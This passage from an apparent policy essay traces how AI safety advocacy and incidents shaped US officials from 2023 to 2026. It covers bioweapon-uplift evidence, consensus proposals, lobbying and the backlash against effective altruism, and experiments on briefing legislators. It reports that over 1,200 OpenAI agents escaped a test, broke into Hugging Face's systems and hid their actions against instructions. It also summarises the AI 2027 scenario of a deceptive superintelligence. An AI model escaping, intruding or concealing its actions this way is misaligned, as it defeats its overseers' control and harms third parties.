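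In November 2023 a LessWrong user called 1a3orn published "Propaganda or Science", a critique of this literature. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued against openly releasing the most capable models. Many of the cited works relied on one another, and the chains of citations mostly ended at the MIT exercise. The strongest remaining evidence came from Anthropic, which had not published its data. 1a3orn noted that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts. The critique is a good example of forum users correcting their own side, though it appeared months after the claims had reached Congress.

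RAND then ran the missing comparison. Its interim report in October 2023 gave examples of chatbot responses but no results from the comparison, and *The Guardian* covered it under the headline that chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks. The full results came out in January 2024. Small teams played attackers and had up to seven weeks to write a plan. RAND assigned some teams the internet alone and others the internet plus a chatbot. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Open Philanthropy had also funded biosecurity work at RAND, so this result counts against the accusation that the donor's money always buys the same answer.

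The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it tested only the models of 2023, so it could not show what later models would do. Amodei's testimony in July 2023 had been about later systems, which he expected in two or three years, but listeners could easily forget that qualification.

By 2025 the evidence was more worrying. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. In May that year Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices. But a high score on a written test does not guarantee success in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory over eight weeks. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the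 core sequence, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The models in that trial dated from mid-2025. Anthropic tested Mythos the following spring and found that biologists using it wrote better protocols for a difficult virus than people had with earlier models. In a separate exercise, participants with doctorates in biology tried to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model greatly strengthens skills people already have.

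A lawmaker who accepted the claims of 2023 would have believed in a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated, while one who read only RAND's trial would have missed how much the models later improved. Whether AI helps novices remains the most disputed question, since the best laboratory trial found no clear benefit for them, but the evidence that it can speed up trained people has become much stronger.

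### Better research

In December 2023, six weeks after 1a3orn's critique, six leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the director of NIST about weak evidence in AI safety research. They had learned that NIST planned to fund outside organisations through its new AI Safety Institute. They complained that the field's findings were often "self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism, and that the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to choose recipients openly and on merit, and to hold them to the same scientific standards as anyone else.

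The legislators still wanted NIST to lead work on AI safety. Their complaint matched what critics inside the field had found, and it still applies. Navaie, whose pilot found no independent checks in ten alignment papers, has proposed a code of eight principles for AI safety research. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers on each principle. Researchers could choose among four levels of disclosure to protect dangerous or commercially secret details. The code would make the evidence for a safety claim easier for outsiders to inspect and challenge, but it would not certify any AI system as safe.

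In a trial scoring of eight papers, agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The papers scored close to zero on giving a structured, quantified account of what remained uncertain. This gap matters for briefings because an advocate can more easily leave out a paragraph of caveats on page 30 than a margin of error printed beside a number.

Better research norms would have helped with the bioweapons papers, whose main weakness was a missing comparison. They would have helped less with the leaflet, because the caveats disappeared after the research was published. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had published their scores and alternative explanations, and Mertens and colleagues had stated their quality standard. An advocate can easily prevent this loss by printing the original sentence and its page number beside each claim. A staffer could then have seen within minutes that Anthropic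 found it hard to be confident.

### A common reference

Officials can also check a claim against a summary that no single campaign or company controls. The main one is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Bengio led a team of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They published the first full edition in January 2025. The authors may use work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it to be high quality. This lets them cover a fast-moving subject, but it makes readers depend on their judgement.

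The report's strength is that it preserves disagreement and uncertainty. The second edition, from February 2026, stated that several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. An advocate who copied that sentence would have avoided the mistake Torres made two months later. But more than a hundred people work on the report for many months, so it could not have covered the Mythos results, which appeared in the same month as his leaflet. The first edition was also nearly 300 pages long, far more than a busy staffer will read.

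Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the report the best available synthesis of the evidence, but argues that forming a consensus also requires bringing researchers together to work out what they can jointly endorse. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, so it has a stronger claim to represent the field than a government summit does.

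His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who argue until they agree instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. The veto addresses the problem of lost caveats, because the people who did the research approve the version officials read.

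Bommasani proposes starting small, with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He suggests beginning with the questions of which tests of AI models to trust and how to set compute thresholds. Both depend heavily on technical knowledge, and legislators have already had to decide them without agreed advice.

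He answers two objections. Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has widened its scope many times. Others think the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it.

Two further problems are harder to solve. NeurIPS depends on money from the AI industry, which has a stake in what the reports conclude. And as Bommasani acknowledges, critics of the climate panel say that seeking consensus leads it to favour expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about the extreme outcomes, so a consensus report might say a lot about testing methods and very little about extinction, which an official could wrongly take as reassurance. After Bommasani wrote the proposal,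 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI, partly modelled on the climate panel, and it would face the same problem.

### Opposed experts in one room

Hearing both sides at once is a quicker remedy, but the exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg shows that it achieves little on its own. Each made a partly true claim, neither had to produce data, and the meeting was closed, so outside experts could not correct them. The senators learned that the two men disagreed but not what evidence would settle the dispute.

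The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried a slower version in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to read, debate and make forecasts for eight weeks. Neither group moved much. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%. The two groups expected fairly similar things in the next few years, but disagreed much more about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, so an official has little reason to expect the next test result to end the argument.

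Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In November 2025, Larsen and Narayanan published such a list with three colleagues. Larsen had co-written a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, while Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. They agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that outside auditing is useful, and that governments need more capacity to track what AI can do. Officials can act on those points without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

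## Why did many officials turn hostile after 2023, and why did the ideas return?

Effective altruism's reputation had been suffering since November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX was run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, a New York jury convicted him of fraud. Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement for almost destroying the company.

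### Lobbying and a veto

By spring 2024, a loose alliance led by IBM and Meta was lobbying Congress against strict rules for advanced AI. It also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. IBM and Meta also released models for anyone to download, which a licensing system could have made difficult.

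Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the House task force on AI. In 2023 Lieu called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later he told Politico that fear alone was not enough to justify a law, and asked what harm Congress would be preventing. Obernolte, who had been talking to IBM and its allies for months, called licensing "the wrong path". He said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer feared "an army of evil robots".

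The lobbyists had access to both men, but Lieu's question was fair regardless of who prompted it. RAND had just found no significant benefit from using chatbots to plan a biological attack, and no AI agent had broken out of a company's test. In December 2024 the task force issued 66 findings and 89 recommendations. According to the House Science Committee (2026), many of them fit the AI Action Plan that Trump published in July 2025.

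The hardest fight was over California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut them down. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill and, according to From the New World's *The past and future of AI safety*, drafted it "in all but name". Hundreds of academics, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it unworkable. So did prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna.

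Elon Musk supported the bill, and so did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. From the New World, which is hostile to effective altruism, therefore exaggerates when it concludes that almost everyone outside the movement opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked Li and other experts to advise him on a better approach. Their report helped shape SB 53, the milder law he signed a year later.

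### A new administration

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, which made the lobbyists' warnings about China more persuasive. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

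David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known charge against the advocates. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules in a company's own favour, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Deborah Raji had raised a similar worry about licences in 2023. But Anthropic had just supported SB 53, which exempts small companies from its heaviest duties and is therefore poorly suited to shutting out start-ups.

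A month later, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI (Fortune, 2025). This fits poorly with the earlier accusation, which was about a company seeking profit rather than donors pursuing a belief.

Republicans in Congress were less hostile than the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory tests for advanced models.

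### A scenario, a book and a senator

The forums' arguments reached new readers in 2025 in two popular forms. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two others published *AI 2027*, a scenario, online in April. In it, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Each generation of agents helps build a better one, until the company has a superintelligence that only pretends to share its makers' aims. China is close behind, and officials have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and the AI kills everyone, and in the other they slow down in time to keep control.

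The scenario combined recursive self-improvement with Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it also had a president, spies and a rival power, which officials deal with every day. Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but he drew from it the same worry about China that the lobbyists had used against regulation. When Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

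Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and it became a bestseller. They proposed an international ban under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes their turn to the public as a sharp change after decades of treating mass persuasion as a distraction.

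In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. *‘Slow this thing down’*, from his Senate office, records that on the same trip he met technology executives and told an audience at Stanford that Congress was "very unprepared for the tsunami that is coming". Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 but now shared Sanders's alarm, stood beside him.

Sanders soon made extinction one of his main arguments. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new data centres, and he said AI could affect "even our very survival as human beings". In April he discussed the "existential threat" with American and Chinese scientists. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised him for inviting the Chinese scientists. Sanders answered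 that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could talk too.

The meeting in Berkeley can't have started his interest in AI, because he had already appeared in public with Geoffrey Hinton the previous November and called for a halt to data centres in December. His main complaint, that a few billionaires were deciding everyone's future, was one he had made about other industries for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares may have made him more confident about extinction, but nobody outside the meeting can say by how much.

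By then, advocates had persuaded some important people but had not built a large movement. On 21 March, about 200 people marched past AI companies in San Francisco in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history.

### The agents that escaped

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and the start-up Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to help them complete their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

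Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act two days later, and Obernolte introduced an amended version of his own bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day. "The danger of advanced frontier AI models is no longer theoretical," Lieu said in a press release quoted in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). In 2024 he had asked what harm a law would prevent, and the actions of OpenAI's agents were now an example. This is the clearest case of an event persuading an official after advocates had failed to.

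Two days is very little time to write a bill, but Obernolte already had a text to amend, and SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier. As in 2023, the event made officials want to act, and earlier work gave them something to propose.

People from the community also helped to explain the event. METR, the testing organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, investigated the attack and published a 91-page report. One of the investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. According to Platformer, her account and another revived the debate about whether lawmakers should find ways to slow AI development. Platformer also quotes the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought LessWrong's readers would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as fiction. Investigators from an ordinary security firm might have written more about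 passwords and less about why the agents cooperated.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, signed it. Ball said he wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*), whereas Yudkowsky wants a ban.

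In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. Coxon gave up his job partly to be heard, so his resignation was a piece of advocacy as well as an event. People were already alarmed about rogue agents, so the separate effect of his resignation is impossible to measure. The same month, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis called for slower development.

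The order of events roughly separates the effects of advocacy from those of incidents. SB 53, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Sanders's first warnings about survival all came before the Hugging Face attack, so advocates had made progress without it. Lieu's bill and the company heads' calls for a slowdown came after it. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his proposal to ban superintelligence on 3 September, but he was already worried, so the attack may have changed his demands more than his beliefs.

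Events did not always help the advocates. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a young man who had written about existential risk and posted in an online group run by PauseAI, a protest organisation. PauseAI condemned the attack, but the attack gave critics a reason to call warnings of extinction dangerous in themselves.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

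The company heads' calls for a slowdown threatened a policy the administration had staked a great deal on. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Officials also feared that China would catch up if American companies slowed down alone.

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects these remarks and reports the administration's argument for them, that the safety advocates'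 policies would let China win the AI race. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists "as the enemy".

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had used similar language in February, when he accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". His anger was about a contract dispute and had little to do with extinction. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

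An outside political adviser to Trump also wrote a memo about effective altruism that circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp line refers to some members' interest in whether the animals can suffer. The adviser also named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei has said he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said, "I don't identify with that terminology." The memo was right that the siblings have close personal and financial links with the movement, but two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded it.

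The movement also had critics outside Trump's circle of allies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's members held "crazy" and dangerous beliefs. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

Most Americans did not share Trump's view that the danger was a hoax. In a Politico poll that month, 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, took this as a sign that worry had grown since the campaign began. A single poll cannot show a rise, and the news about rogue agents would explain one at least as well as the campaign would.

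People can also believe in a risk without caring much about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. A politician who read both results could reasonably conclude that most voters would accept rules to prevent catastrophe but few would choose a candidate because of them.

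### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these promises as voluntary. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

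The companies agreed to the first deadlines on 3 December, with SpaceX, which had bought xAI, in its place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
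| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The White House said the controls would "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models did not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Trump's 2025 Action Plan had left alignment out of its heading on safety research. A White House safety agreement now included it, though in the narrow sense of preventing behavior much like that of OpenAI's agents in July.

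The accord is much weaker than what most advocates wanted. Each company hires its own auditor, and no regulator can stop it from releasing a model. But after attacking effective altruists during September, the administration ended the month by asking for outside checks, which effective altruists had recommended for years. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. That explanation is more convincing than a change in officials' opinion of the movement, because Trump's allies were still attacking it in the week before the signing.

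### Did the movement organise the alarm?

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Wang's best evidence concerns the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Two non-profits that helped organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, have links to people or donors in the effective altruism movement. Many Anthropic employees signed the letter, and the company is the main funder of a group that puts money into pro-regulation campaigns. These connections are relevant to whether the letter was a spontaneous appeal by worried engineers.

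Some of the links Wang draws are weak. Page Hedley of Guidelight worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but he joined Longview in 2024, after the fund had collapsed. His colleague Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is unlikely to attract people who want to stop it. Wang also describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, while Nolan describes it as a request for the means to slow AI down if necessary. Wang notes that Anthropic ranks high among contributors to Lieu and Obernolte, but American companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee.

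Advocates did coordinate, as campaigners on most subjects do. But they did not cause OpenAI's agents to break into another company, and the employees who signed had shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. The other side was organised too. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had raised more than $75 million according to its official filings, and claimed to have raised $140 million. Wang would have a much stronger case with evidence that someone had invented or exaggerated the incident, or told officials what to do in return for money.

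### Is it too close to the companies?

Other critics think the movement has done far too little to slow AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine backed by the Center for AI Safety, so this is partly a disagreement within the field.

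Money is one reason for concern. Effective altruists took jobs at AI companies because they worried about AI, the companies became enormously valuable, and some of the employees' wealth now goes to organisations that are supposed to check those companies. This can matter even if nobody gives an order, because a researcher who criticises Anthropic may be criticising the employer of friends and the source of a future grant.

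The other reason is the movement's past. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that its activists have so far only sped AI up. *What just happened?*, an essay by an insider, similarly argues that alignment researchers helped three leading companies advance "under the banner of safety". A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed it partly as alignment research, but it also made ChatGPT polite and useful enough to sell.

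Defenders reply that other people would have built these systems anyway, with fewer safeguards. They can also point to what insiders have done: companies adopted policies on dangerous abilities, employees signed the July letter, and Coxon could criticise Anthropic with authority because he had worked there. No one can test whether AI would have advanced more slowly without the movement. The financial problem is easier to deal with, because an organisation that evaluates AI companies can refuse money from their shareholders, though it may struggle to replace it.

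Williams and the White House are unlikely to both be completely right. If effective altruists are too attached to the companies to slow them down, they are unlikely to be leading a plot against American AI. But the movement has no single policy, and its members include both people who build the most powerful models and people who protest outside the companies' offices.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

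*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets. It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that talk of AI as humanity's saviour or destroyer hides the question of who is responsible when a system does harm. Legislators do have limited time, and hours spent on a machine that might exist in 2030 leave fewer for women whose faces have been put into pornographic videos or workers who have just lost their jobs.

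The evidence that worry about existential risk pushes out worry about immediate harms is weak, at least among the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. However, these were short surveys, and respondents, unlike legislators, did not have to choose which bills get a hearing.

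Some safety advocates fear that a popular movement would neglect the risk of human extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that such a movement would take on demands about jobs, children and data centres until it dropped extinction altogether. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks those other concerns will bring people to protests, and that legislation won't address extinction unless campaigners raise them too. Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to combine these concerns with warnings about extinction. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left.

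### Do the ideas still need the community?

On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both spoke at a conference in Washington about the dangers of AI. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) found that their policy proposals were very different. Either man's position can be explained without effective altruism. Sanders talks about oligarchs, and Bannon appeals to Trump's supporters. Hinton and Bengio had reached their conclusions mostly by watching the technology improve rather than through effective altruism.

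Even effective altruists are dropping the label. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, because ties to a niche philosophy would make it harder to form the political alliances they want. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people already see effective altruism as a "legacy movement". If this continues, attacks on the movement will apply to fewer of the people arguing for AI safety.

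Officials can now worry about losing control of AI without having heard of LessWrong, but they still depend on the community for much of the detailed work. According to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, hosted the September conference. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that in July Larsen was promoting a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. A senator who wants to know how two rival governments could check each other's data centres will probably still need to talk to someone who knows LessWrong.

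## Do briefings and placed experts change what officials do?

If a senator takes on a fellow who knows about AI and then introduces an AI bill, the fellow may have caused the bill, or the senator may have wanted a fellow because she was already planning it. An outsider would see the same events either way. This attribution problem affects most of the evidence about the influence of AI safety advocates. Lawmakers who agreed to meet ControlAI may have been ready to sign its statement before they met, and the White House may have wanted the provisions of its 2023 order before RAND recommended any.

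The difficulty arises because, as the political scientist Adam Zelizer (2018) writes in *Legislating while Learning*, "information is not randomly provided." Party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know, and advocates choose whom to visit. Comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators therefore mixes the effect of the briefing with the effect of whatever led to the meeting. Researchers can separate the two by assigning briefings at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be much the same in every other way, including in intentions that nobody can observe. Several teams have done this with real officials, though on subjects far from AI.

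### Research for congressional offices

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, reported in 2021 on what they believed was the first randomised trial of a programme to increase Congress's use of research. It covered policy on children and families, and involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. The programme, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, worked in four steps:

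1. A trained associate asked an office's staff about their goals and what evidence they needed.
2. The programme trained researchers in how Congress works, how to write for it and what the lobbying rules allow.
3. It matched researchers with offices and arranged meetings.
4. Offices could then ask for fact sheets, testimony or comments on a draft bill.

The other offices received only research material that was already public. Most of the people who answered the team's surveys were legislative assistants or others of similar rank, like the staffers Wasil met in 2023.

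After the meetings, staff in the programme valued research for understanding issues 7% more highly than the control group did. They did not value it more as a direct basis for policy or as support for a position they already held. In the six months after the programme began, 23.3% more of its offices than of the control offices introduced bills on children and families that contained research language. If that is a relative difference and the groups were equal in size, roughly 72% of the programme's offices did so, compared with 58% of the control offices. The programme's offices were no more likely than the control offices to introduce a bill on children and families, with or without research language.

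The programme therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote bills, which is a smaller achievement than changing what they wanted. The coders looked for references to studies and statistics or calls for more research, which a sponsor can add to a bill without changing what it does. The team was also testing its own programme. In Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), team members mistakenly wrote that legislators in the programme had introduced "23% more bills that reference research evidence". The original figure was for offices, not bills.

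Many of the same researchers tried a cheaper method during the pandemic, described in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). They emailed research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and to their staff, once or twice a week for about a year. Another 1,016 legislators received none. Legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts about Covid that contained research language, but 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. The trial measured only what legislators wrote online, so it doesn't show whether they voted differently.

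### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Zelizer measured an outcome closer to a decision, how often legislators cosponsored a bill (added their names to a colleague's proposal), in the lower house of a Southern state that he does not name. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus offered 76 legislators individual briefings on four of 16 bills to help veterans, with the four randomly chosen for each legislator. The staffer used a one-page research report on each bill. The other 12 bills served as a comparison for the same legislator.

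Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they were due a briefing and 8.1% of the rest. The increase is about five percentage points, or more than 60% in relative terms because the base rate was low. The briefings mainly influenced legislators who had often supported the sponsor's other bills. Those who seldom had were about as likely to cosponsor with a briefing as without one. The briefings mostly helped legislators act on sympathies they already had, which is why Zelizer warns that better information could polarise a legislature.

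One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who had heard about the error were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill than those who hadn't, even though the sponsor had corrected it by then. Zelizer cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one bill that he picked out afterwards. Still, the result suggests that an honest briefing can reduce support, which an advocate who measures success by signatures would count as a failure.

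The following year, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether an outsider could do as well as the caucus staffer in the same legislature (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The staffer and a citizen advocate gave the same information to different legislators, again chosen at random. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned there and knew many of the members.

| Who gave the briefing | Bills cosponsored | Estimated effect, in points | Standard error |
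|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | | |
| Advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 | 2.1 |
| Staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 | 3.1 |

The raw figures overstate the staffer's effect because, by chance, the staffer was assigned more briefings on two bills that were popular anyway. The estimated effects correct for this. A true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the staffer's could be anywhere from −2 to +10 points and the advocate's from −5 to +3. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staffers may be more credible than advocates. Their data fit that conclusion but do not establish it, since the two ranges overlap. Zelizer's first experiment had a clearer result and gives stronger support to the case for staffers.

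In three further experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a Northern state and asked for supportive tweets. Hardly any legislators tweeted, and sending a research report made no detectable difference. These are weaker tests, because an email is easy to ignore and a lobbyist may care little about tweets. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying changed legislators' public positions, but only when the lobbyist took a staffer to dinner instead of making the case in the capitol.

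A fellow who works in a congressional office resembles the staffer in these experiments, while Wasil and García Martínez resemble the advocate. If the pattern holds for AI, an office would listen more to a fellow than to a visitor with the same facts. But the caucus staffer worked for the legislators. A fellow whose salary comes from a donor with views on AI may have less credibility, especially now that the press and Senator Cruz have begun asking who pays the fellows.

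All these legislators were also deciding whether to support bills that somebody else had already drafted. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when officials are choosing subjects and writing provisions. RAND made its recommendations for Biden's order at that stage, and advocates who bring a draft bill to a meeting are also acting then. Experiments on cosponsorship would not measure that earlier influence.

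They can also miss what happens after the briefing. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes research finding that when legislators join a new committee in the middle of a term, their usual cosponsors start voting with them more often on that committee's subject. An advocate who persuades one respected committee member may therefore gain several votes from legislators who never attended a briefing.

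Learning what voters think may sway officials more than policy research does. In 2008 researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. García Martínez brings a national poll to her meetings, and these results suggest that a local one might be more persuasive.

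### Mayors who could act on what they learned

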